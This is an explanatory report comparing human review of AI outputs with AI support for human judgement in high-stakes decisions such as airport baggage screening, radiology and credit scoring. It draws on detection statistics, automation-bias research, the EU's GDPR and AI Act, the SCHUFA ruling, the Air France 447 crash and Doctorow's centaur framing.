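# Human review of AI outputs and AI support for human judgement in high-stakes decisions

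## The two arrangements and how to compare them

Organisations now use AI in decisions where people can lose their lives, freedom or income. Software reads mammograms, scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and marks possible weapons in luggage X-rays. A person is usually involved too, so the organisation has to decide how to divide the work. It can have the AI produce an answer and a person check it, or have a person decide with the AI's help. Researchers, regulators and vendors often use one name for both arrangements, which makes them hard to compare.

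Airport detection software could be used in three ways when a bag goes through an X-ray machine. The software could analyse the image and return "reject", and an officer would then accept or overturn that verdict. Alternatively, the officer could search the image and decide whether to open the bag, while the software draws a box round a dense shape near the hinge. In the third case, the software's verdict would control the gate on the belt directly, and nobody would look at the bag.

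In *output review*, the AI first produces a decision, score or draft, and a person then approves, changes or rejects it, as when a person checks the AI's verdict on a bag. In *judgement support*, a person makes the decision and the AI supplies information, marks, warnings or a second opinion, such as the box on the officer's screen. An *automated decision*, such as the gate opening by itself, takes effect without a person judging that case, though people may have set the threshold beforehand and may read the logs afterwards.

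Three questions tell these apart: who judges first, what the other party sees, and whose answer stands if nobody acts.

A reviewer starts from a finished answer, while a supported officer starts from the bag and some material about it, which may stop well short of an answer. When judgement support does include a recommendation, its timing can vary. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, which shows the recommendation from the outset, from a human-first one, which asks for a provisional decision before showing any recommendation. AI-first support is similar to output review because the person sees the AI's recommendation before forming a judgement.

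*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two positions a person can occupy. The person may be a gate, whose contribution every decision requires, or a switch, who can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs to its end. Output review can take either form. If the officer looks away for a minute, the bag waits when sign-off is required, but with a veto window the belt moves on and the machine's answer stands. Judgement support always makes the person a gate, because there is no decision without them. With either a sign-off system or a support system, then, no decision is made when nobody acts, and the two differ in who does the judging.

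### "Human in the loop"

The usual phrase, "human in the loop", can refer to either arrangement. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for systems in which the AI drives the decision and people correct it. The paper calls the reverse "AI-in-the-loop", as when a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain, the software suggests reconsidering, and the physician keeps or changes the prescription. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Swiss attitudes, uses "human-in-the-loop" for that reverse case, where the person keeps primary authority, and describes a person who supervises an AI's decisions as "on the loop".

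The phrase "human in the loop" is unclear partly because it developed separately in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In machine learning, the human may only be labelling data. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, defines the phrase to include both a doctor who uses AI for a first reading of X-rays and a worker who cleans the training data. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues think the vagueness is convenient because it lets a vendor suggest safety without describing what the person does. They would rather ask whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the human contributes, and whether the machine acts unless someone stops it.

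*Human oversight* is the legal and policy term for people monitoring an AI system with the power to intervene. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. A person can be involved in a decision without providing oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the gate-and-switch distinction to the officer who must approve every output, and concludes that a gate passed routinely provides no oversight.

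That failure also blurs the line between support and review. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes automated aids that commonly recommend an answer on whether a bag holds a target, and usually leave the final decision to the screener. This is nominally judgement support, but if the screener habitually reads the recommendation and presses the matching key, they are only confirming the machine's answer, and the system has become output review. Baum and Laux offer a usable test, which is whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. Their example of a judge with a risk score passes, because the judge could still reach a judgement without the score, using the case file, legal reasoning and an impression of the defendant.

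Time also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people from psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, a little under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Review can presumably also become much closer to supported judgement if the reviewer has time to study the whole image before looking at the AI's verdict.

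### Levels of automation

Engineers have had a finer scale since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the scale in order to criticise it. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto; at level 10 it ignores the human. Judgement support falls roughly at levels 2 to 4, output review at 5 and 6, and automated decisions from 7 upwards. The step from 5 to 6 is a bigger change than the numbering suggests, because a human who does not respond blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

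In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, added four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A scanner can then automate much of the analysis and leave the choice to an officer. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other, whereas a good design can have plenty of both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by acting in a computer or other environment, by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. Similarly, however accurate a baggage detector is, its owner can still limit it to drawing boxes.

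### Measuring detection

Comparing the arrangements requires measures that apply equally to a person, a machine and the pair. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) sets out the standard ones. The *hit rate* is the share of bags with a prohibited item that the screener stops, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless bags that they stop. Neither is informative alone, because a screener who stops every bag scores 100% on both.

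*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", tries to separate the ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones from mere readiness to raise an alarm. The model behind it supposes that every image leaves the screener with some amount of evidence for a weapon. Across harmless bags this evidence follows a bell curve; across bags with weapons it follows another of the same width, centred further along. The screener stops any bag whose evidence passes a chosen threshold. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is

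d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) about −1.28. A d′ of zero is guesswork.

In theory, moving the threshold leaves d′ alone. In baggage screening it doesn't quite. Sterchi and colleagues asked 31 professional screeners to work as usual on some images and, on others, to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who did become readier to object, the hit rate for items familiar from training rose from 0.79 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 0.09 to 0.25. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, though eye tracking gave no sign that they were searching worse. The likely reason is that weapons vary in difficulty, which makes their curve wider than the one for harmless bags. A variant measure allows for this:

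dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the weapon curve. The researchers recommend reporting dₐ, calculated with s = 0.5, alongside d′.

Two further measures depend on the mix of cases. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that contain a real target or, when a person is reviewing an AI's work, a real error. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct. *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, cites several studies in which people complied more with an automated alarm as its positive predictive value rose.

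### A worked example

A hypothetical airport screens 100,000 bags, 20 of which contain a weapon. Its machine has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Its officer's rates are 0.80 and 0.05, slightly better than the 0.70 and 0.07 that Sterchi and colleagues measured in a second test of professional screeners.

The machine alone finds 18 weapons and raises 9,998 false alarms, so about 0.2% of its alarms are correct. The percentage is this low because weapons are rare, not because the machine is faulty. It flags nine-tenths of the bags that hold a weapon and a tenth of the harmless ones, but there are far more harmless bags. If a quarter of the bags held a weapon, 75% of the same machine's alarms would be correct.

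The airport can combine the two judgements by a fixed rule. If it stops a bag only when both object, the hit rate is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. If it stops a bag when either objects, a weapon gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the time, and a harmless bag passes only when both clear it, which happens 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time.

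| Rule for stopping a bag | Weapons found, of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine objects | 18 | 9,998 | 0.18% | 2.56 |
| Person objects | 16 | 4,999 | 0.32% | 2.49 |
| Both must object | 14.4 | about 500 | 2.8% | 3.16 |
| Either may object | 19.6 | about 14,500 | 0.14% | 3.11 |

The two combined rules have almost the same d′, and both beat the machine and the person alone. They differ in how readily they raise an alarm. Moving from the "both" rule to the "either" rule finds 5.2 more weapons and stops about 14,000 more harmless bags, or roughly 2,700 extra searches per extra weapon. Whether the extra searches are worthwhile depends on the weapon and on the burden of a search, and d′ measures neither. The near tie between machine and person may also depend on the measure used. The machine leads by 2.43 to 2.10 on dₐ with s at 0.5, if the same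 curve shapes hold for both.

The rules also differ in how much work they give the officer. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, tested both on 33,819 images from airport checkpoints, with the machine going first. Under "Clear-priority", their version of "both must object", the officer sees only the bags that the machine rejected. Under "Reject-priority", where either may object, the officer sees only the bags that it cleared. At the imaginary airport, the officer would see 10,016 images under Clear-priority and 89,984 under Reject-priority. An officer who sees every bag and may overturn the machine in both directions follows neither rule, so the table gives points of comparison for ordinary review and support but does not predict how they will perform.

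(Readers of that study should watch its vocabulary. Its "false alarm rate" of 37.4% for the machine is the share of alarms that were wrong. Of the harmless bags, the machine stopped about 20%. The alarms were right so much more often than at the imaginary airport because about a quarter of the bags held contraband, most of it power banks.)

### When errors are not independent

The combined figures assume that the person's errors are independent of the machine's. This means the person is no more likely to wrongly reject a harmless bag if the machine also did, and no more likely to miss a weapon if the machine also missed it. Huang and colleagues ran their model on images that inspectors had already judged, so their counts allow a rough check of this assumption. Of 25,192 harmless bags, the inspectors wrongly rejected 1,224 and the model 4,952. If the errors were independent, both would have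 rejected about 241 of the same bags, but the actual number was 479. The study records no contraband that both missed, though independent errors would produce about 33 cases, so the expert who reviewed the decisions may also have missed some.

Misses are more dangerous when the person and the machine share them. If the officer would also miss the two weapons that the imaginary machine misses, "either may object" finds 18 weapons, no more than the machine alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result for advice. In its model, when the person's information and the AI's overlap heavily, assistance is never the best design, and the best design switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

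All this can happen even when neither party sees the other's work. Showing the person the machine's answer breaks the independence assumption outright, because the answer becomes part of the evidence the person judges by. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. At the X-ray belt, an officer with this bias opens a harmless bag because the software rejected it, or lets a knife through because the software drew no box around it.

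In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for knives with an aid whose text verdict was right 93% of the time. Of the statistical models the researchers compared, the least efficient came closest to the results. It assumed that a person adopts the aid's verdict half the time. An officer who did that at the imaginary airport would find 17 weapons and raise about 7,500 false alarms, for a d′ of 2.48, slightly below what either the machine or the officer achieves alone.

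## The case for having a person check the AI's output

An officer who adopts the AI's output half the time does not improve on it. Defenders of output review therefore need to show that reviewers can do better than that, or that a check is worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy, and they argue for both.

### What a reviewer can add

People and AI systems tend to fail in different ways. Radiologists can miss an abnormality on a scan, or focus on one striking feature and overlook another. Software can go wrong because of a bug, or because of a change to the image too small for anyone to notice. Wadden (2024), in *Naming and Diffusing the Understanding Objection in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when a clinician checks the software, each can make up for the other's weaknesses. As in the imaginary airport example, the check is more useful when the two sets of errors overlap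 less.

One of Wadden's examples is RapidAI, software that alerts doctors to possible blocked blood vessels in the scans of stroke patients. In a comparison on 500 sets of images, eight human readers with varying experience did better than the software, and the researchers warned that relying on it alone could lead to wrong judgements about many patients' eligibility for treatment. As Wadden concedes, the doctors were being compared with the software, not checking its output. The study therefore shows that the software makes many errors, but other experiments are needed to test whether reviewers catch them.

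An AI system can also use only the information in its data. Suppose a lender's software marks an applicant down for three missed payments. The file may not show that she was in hospital at the time, or that the payments were owed by someone else with the same name. The software may still assign its score high confidence, because nothing in the file looks odd. A clerk could learn the truth in a minute by phoning her, but a reviewer with no information beyond the file and the score has no such advantage.

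### Someone who can listen and answer

The applicant might also feel she is owed the phone call, whether or not it changes the result. Many defenders of review hold that a person facing a serious decision should be able to put their case to a human who has the power to change it. Better software does not give them that hearing. The Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI, which Wadden cites, states that a human should take the final decision wherever someone's life, quality of life or reputation is at stake, if time and circumstances permit.

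In medicine, the demand takes the form of informed consent. A patient can consent only to what she understands, and critics of medical AI argue that a "black box" system gives her no reasons, while a fully transparent one gives her more detail than she can use. Wadden answers that a clinician who has checked the diagnosis can explain it to her, or explain why the system got it wrong, much as doctors already explain genetic tests. This is a good answer when the clinician can see the information the system used. But Wadden also values these systems because they can use information that a human could not have seen, and in those cases the clinician can explain much less.

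Most people do seem to want a human involved. Baumann and colleagues asked representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults, in 2022 and again in 2023, for the best way to make seven kinds of decision, from spotting fake news to releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, only 7% of the answers in 2023 favoured AI alone. That is weaker support for output review than it looks:

| Preferred way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
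|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, a human always checks | 30% | 26% |
| Human decides, AI advises | 42% | 41% |
| Human alone | 18% | 26% |

The researchers call the two middle options "conceptually very similar", but respondents clearly preferred one to the other. Review also lost the most support after ChatGPT appeared. These answers are now three years old, and people have used AI a great deal since.

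Defenders of human review also want someone to be answerable for the result. A hospital can discipline a doctor and a court can cross-examine one, but neither can do the same to a program. Faas and colleagues list accountability among the ethical reasons for oversight, though critics reply that a reviewer may be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

### Scarce experts

Checking a draft can be quicker than doing the work. Suppose a task takes t minutes from scratch and checking a draft takes c minutes. If a share e of the drafts need a repair that takes r minutes, review saves time when

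c + e × r < t

A radiologist might need ten minutes to write a report but only four to check one drafted by an AI. If one draft in five is bad and takes another ten minutes to redo, the average is six minutes a case, so the same radiologist could handle two-thirds more patients.

But the easiest way to reduce the checking time, c, is to look less carefully. If the radiologist has to study the whole scan to find what the draft left out, c gets close to t, the time the work would take without the draft, and the saving disappears. The argument that checking a draft saves scarce time therefore conflicts with the argument that it catches errors, and an organisation that wants both benefits needs a way to make errors quick to find.

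The person can also save time by checking only some cases, such as the bags the machine rejected, but then nobody looks for the weapons it missed.

Wadden expects a saving because the AI replaces one of two human readers. This fits Britain, where two clinicians read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so there is no second reader to replace. The largest figure in Wadden's paper, an 88% cut in the second reader's workload, comes from a mammography study that suggested using the AI as the second reader. Wadden also doubts that clinicians would get to spend the spare time with patients, given hospitals' backlogs and billing rules.

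### Why the person should go second

Wadden rejects that order because of how it affects the doctor's position in the hospital, a concern that comes from the philosopher Thomas Grote and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens. Once a hospital installs software to check its doctors, a doctor who disagrees with the software has gone against the hospital's safeguard. If the patient then comes to harm, the disagreement looks like malpractice. The safest choice for the doctor is to defer to the software, and administrators who fear lawsuits may press doctors to do so. Grote and Berens see this as defensive medicine, in which clinicians act to protect themselves and not the patient.

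If the AI reads the image first, the clinician becomes the safeguard. Disagreeing with the software is part of the job, and the clinician can defend the decision by pointing to their own reading as well as the system's notes. Wadden expects this second reader to examine the image itself, using the AI's notes as a guide, and to question the AI's recommendation even when they agree with it.

This is an argument about incentives, and Wadden offers no experiment that compares the two orders. Having the doctor go second also seems only to reduce the pressure to defer, not remove it. A doctor who wrongly dismisses an AI's cancer warning will have a damaging record in either order, whatever the hospital calls the doctor's role. A doctor who goes second also sees the AI's answer before forming a view, which may bias the reading. And because Wadden's clinician studies the whole image, some of what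 Wadden defends is shared by review and judgement support.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law includes rights that reflect several of these arguments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

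If a person takes a real part in the decision, it is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, the affected person can ask for a human to intervene afterwards. Organisations are therefore tempted to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of an automated process and saying that the employee decides.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay a loan. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made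 the actual decisions.

The Court considered the three conditions in Article 22. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score. The calculation was plainly automated. As for the effect on OQ, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

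The judges also worried that OQ would be left without an explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

After this ruling, having a lender's employee at the end of the process is not enough to take a score outside Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how closely the outcome follows the score. But the Court set no threshold, so it is unclear how often a bank would have to depart from the scores before they stopped being decisive. The case also involved two organisations, and the reasoning about the gap applies less neatly to a bank that calculates its own scores and has its own staff review them.

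Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on the package in October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

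### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected, while the AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can oversee. This requirement is in *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out.

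Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- (e) stop it safely.

Point (b) applies especially to systems that give information or recommendations that people use in making their own decisions, so Article 14 covers judgement support as well as output review. The requirement is modest, since an officer can know all about automation bias and still miss the knife that the software failed to mark.

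Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the same as the "both must object" rule. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones, and their errors are independent, then 1% of false matches and 81% of true ones pass both checks. The checks must be separate because a colleague who simply agrees with the first person adds no protection. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the most likely uses.

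No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

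Separate aviation security law covers airport scanners. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it writes detailed rules for security equipment that uses AI.

### Rules in Britain and California

Britain has moved away from the EU's general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from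 these rules.

California requires a person at an earlier stage for one kind of decision. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make those decisions. They must do more than approve a draft, because the law requires them to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The express ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer might let software approve straightforward requests and pass the rest to a clinician. Care would then be refused only if the software did not approve it and the clinician decided against it.

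### What effective review needs

Defenders of review do not claim that every reviewer will be effective. Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, hold that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions. They need *causal power* (the means to intervene) and *epistemic access* (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it). They also need *self-control*, which a drunk or exhausted person lacks, and *fitting intentions*, meaning they want to do the job properly.

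In practice, epistemic access includes both the evidence and the competence to read it, and self-control depends partly on having enough time. The twelve people in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops asked for much the same things: a clear account of their responsibilities, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or make sure that borderline cases got a fair grade, rather than check every answer. Focusing checks in this way might also make errors quicker to find.

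One objection is that organisations will meet none of these conditions and still call the result oversight. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to provide oversight, how to enforce it or who the person is. She cites contractors whom OpenAI hired to grade its models' answers, several of whom reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Ben Green raises a similar objection against governments in his survey of oversight policies.

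Defenders reply that a regulator can specify the conditions and audit whether they are met. The AI Act already specifies some of them in Article 14, and Article 26 will require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| Condition | Where the AI Act covers it | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Articles 14(4)(d) and (e), and 26 | Whether overrides take effect, and how often managers reverse them |
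| Access to the evidence | Partly, in Article 14(4)(a) and (c) | Whether reviewers can open the full file, and do |
| Time | At most implied by "support" in Article 26 | Minutes spent on each case |
| Competence | Article 26 | Results on cases with known answers |
| Motive | Not covered | Whether reviewers lose pay or standing when they slow the work down |

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is informative only alongside the system's error rate. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers change 0.5% of its outputs, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. If the system is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the same override rate could mean that they catch every error.

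A better test is to plant errors. An auditor could slip 100 known mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they correct. If they correct 60, their true hit rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The auditor would also need to count the correct outputs that the reviewers wrongly changed.

This largely answers the objection that nobody can tell real review from a formality. It doesn't show that many organisations would pass. The test may also overstate how well their reviewers normally perform, because planted errors make errors more common than usual, and reviewers who keep finding mistakes have more reason to stay alert than they would on an ordinary day.

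## The case for AI that supports a person's own judgement

An audit with planted errors measures how alert people stay while they check work that is usually right. Advocates of judgement support would rather safety not depend on that alertness. If the person makes the judgement, they are already working on the case when the software gets something wrong, and the software can help without always being right.

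### Automate or collaborate

In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) start by distinguishing two kinds of tool. (David Autor is an economist at MIT, and James Manyika is an executive at Google, which sells AI.) An automation tool, such as a dishwasher or an automatic gearbox, replaces the user's skill. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope or a chainsaw, multiplies that skill and does little for someone who has none.

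They think AI can either automate a task or collaborate with the person doing it, but not both at once. Automation is meant to remove the user's need for the skill, so it has to work almost every time, as lifts and gearboxes do. If an expert has to stand by in case the tool fails, it has not achieved that purpose. The expert is also worse off, because they have been watching instead of doing, and a tool designed to deliver answers gives them little to work with when it fails. So a tool that cannot fully automate a task also works badly as a collaboration tool. The standard for a collaboration tool is lower, since a doctor still learns more with an imperfect stethoscope than with none.

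Their main medical example is CheXpert, software that reads chest X-rays much as a radiologist would, but without the patient's history. When the software and a radiologist disagree, the radiologist can only take the software's answer or keep their own, whereas two doctors could talk and find out what one had overlooked. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that seeing the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average.

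A lot depends on what counts as "the same task". A spelling checker corrects some words by itself and underlines others for the writer to consider, so it does both in one document, though never for the same word. A baggage scanner could likewise clear a bag of folded shirts by itself and pass a cluttered one to an officer without having failed. The argument is stronger against systems in which a person has to take over halfway through a case because the machine has failed.

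### Air France 447 and the head-up display

Autor and Manyika's example of such a rescue is Air France Flight 447. It crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described the sequence of events in its 2012 final report.

The Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and one of the two copilots took the controls. The aircraft had not yet stalled, but he pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But by 2:10:51 the stall warning was sounding continuously, meaning the wings were about to lose lift. Lowering the nose would have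 helped, but he kept raising it. The captain, who had been resting, returned at 2:11:42, but nobody identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

Autor and Manyika, following the historian David Mindell, find two design failures here. First, the autopilot did the routine flying and then abruptly returned control at the hardest moment, while the cockpit systems produced at least nineteen warnings and cautions. Second, because the autopilot was usually so good, the pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand. The BEA's findings, as summarized by the Flight Safety Foundation, support the first point. None of the messages on the crew's alert screen gave an explicit indication that could have helped them diagnose the problem quickly.

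Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. It combines the aircraft's direction, pitch, power and airspeed into a single graphic, so the pilot doesn't have to piece them together from several instruments. The pilot still flies the plane, so they get practice with every landing and already have their hands on the controls if the screen freezes during one. Autor and Manyika say airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots use these displays than when automatic systems land the plane. They give no figures, and the comparison would be fair only if the landings took place in similar conditions.

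The contrast is also less clear-cut than it looks. Pilots say they mostly use the display at moments such as take-off and landing in poor visibility, so it would probably not have been in use when Flight 447 got into trouble. Some of the aids the crew did have may also have made things worse. The flight director, which shows the pilot where to point the nose, may have prompted the copilot to keep it up. The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid, while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It started again after he lowered the nose and the readings recovered. A pilot who relied on the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

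So the accident supports the complaint about sudden handovers, but a person who stays in charge can still make mistakes if the aids they rely on fail. Being in charge also doesn't settle who is to blame. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the crash, as DW reported in *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

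### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

The writer Cory Doctorow is more concerned with how the arrangement affects the worker. He calls a worker who has a machine's help a *centaur*, after the mythical creature that is human above the waist and horse below. A driver whose car beeps when something is in the blind spot is a centaur. In a *reverse centaur*, the person assists the machine. Doctorow (2024), in *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*, gives the example of Amazon warehouse workers who stand still while robotic shelves come to them and buzzing wristbands direct them to the next item.

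In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), Doctorow applies the idea to a summer reading guide from the publisher Hearst that recommended books that did not exist. One freelancer had written almost all of a 64-page supplement, a job that Doctorow thinks would normally take dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. He concludes that the freelancer must have used AI without time to check it properly, and that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. Doctorow himself used AI to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts to find a remark he half remembered, then checked the quotation against the recording.

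Both writers were responsible for checking an AI's output, but only Doctorow had chosen the tool and set his own pace. His distinction therefore differs slightly from the one between output review and judgement support. A reviewer with plenty of time and real authority might count as a centaur, while an officer with four seconds to look at a marked-up X-ray might not.

Doctorow's radiology example fits judgement support. A hospital keeps all its radiologists, who read every X-ray themselves, and the AI then gives a second opinion. If the two disagree, the radiologist looks again. Doctorow expects "better radiology, at a higher price", because the hospital pays for the software as well as the extra hours. But he thinks employers buy AI to cut costs, and that vendors therefore sell them a system in which the AI reads the X-rays and fewer radiologists check its readings.

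Using AI to support a radiologist's judgement could take much more of her time than having her review AI drafts. In the earlier example, she took ten minutes to write a report from scratch and averaged six minutes when correcting AI drafts. Suppose that she instead reads every scan herself, the AI disagrees with her about one in ten, and each second look takes five minutes. Her average rises to 10.5 minutes, so the hospital needs 75% more of her time than it would under review. The extra time may still be worthwhile if review misses more errors, which Doctorow expects because people are bad at watching for rare mistakes.

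Hospitals have not cut radiologist jobs so far. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that the profession is growing steadily, although rising demand for scans could make some replacement by AI hard to see.

### Warnings only when the AI disagrees

Under Doctorow's design, the officer at the imaginary airport would judge every bag first, and the software would give a warning only if it disagreed. If their errors are independent, they would disagree about roughly 14,000 of the 100,000 bags, about five of which contain weapons. If the officer always got the second look right, the airport would find 19.6 of the 20 weapons with only 500 or so false alarms. The "either may object" rule finds as many weapons but raises about 14,000 more false alarms. The remaining errors would be those on which the officer and the software agree, which never trigger a warning.

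In practice, second looks would be much less reliable. About 9,500 of the warnings would prompt the officer to reconsider a bag they had just cleared, and fewer than four of those bags would contain a weapon. An officer who learned to ignore these warnings would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The design should work better in a clinic where disease is common, because more of the warnings would be worth acting on.

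### Evidence without a verdict

A radiologist who receives an AI's second opinion may still defer to it when she shouldn't. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller suggests leaving out the AI's opinion altogether. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When more than 100 people at a talk chose between the two, only three preferred Bluster.

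Miller argues that most decision software is like Bluster. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend". The approach can lead people to fix on the recommended answer, and it gives them little help if they reject it.

Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, follows the steps people tend to take to reach a diagnosis. They notice something that needs explaining, think of possible causes, look for evidence about each, and settle on one until new information turns up. Software can help with each step without completing the process. It can point out an unusual reading, cut a long list of causes to a few, lay out the evidence on whichever cause the person is considering, or compare any two causes.

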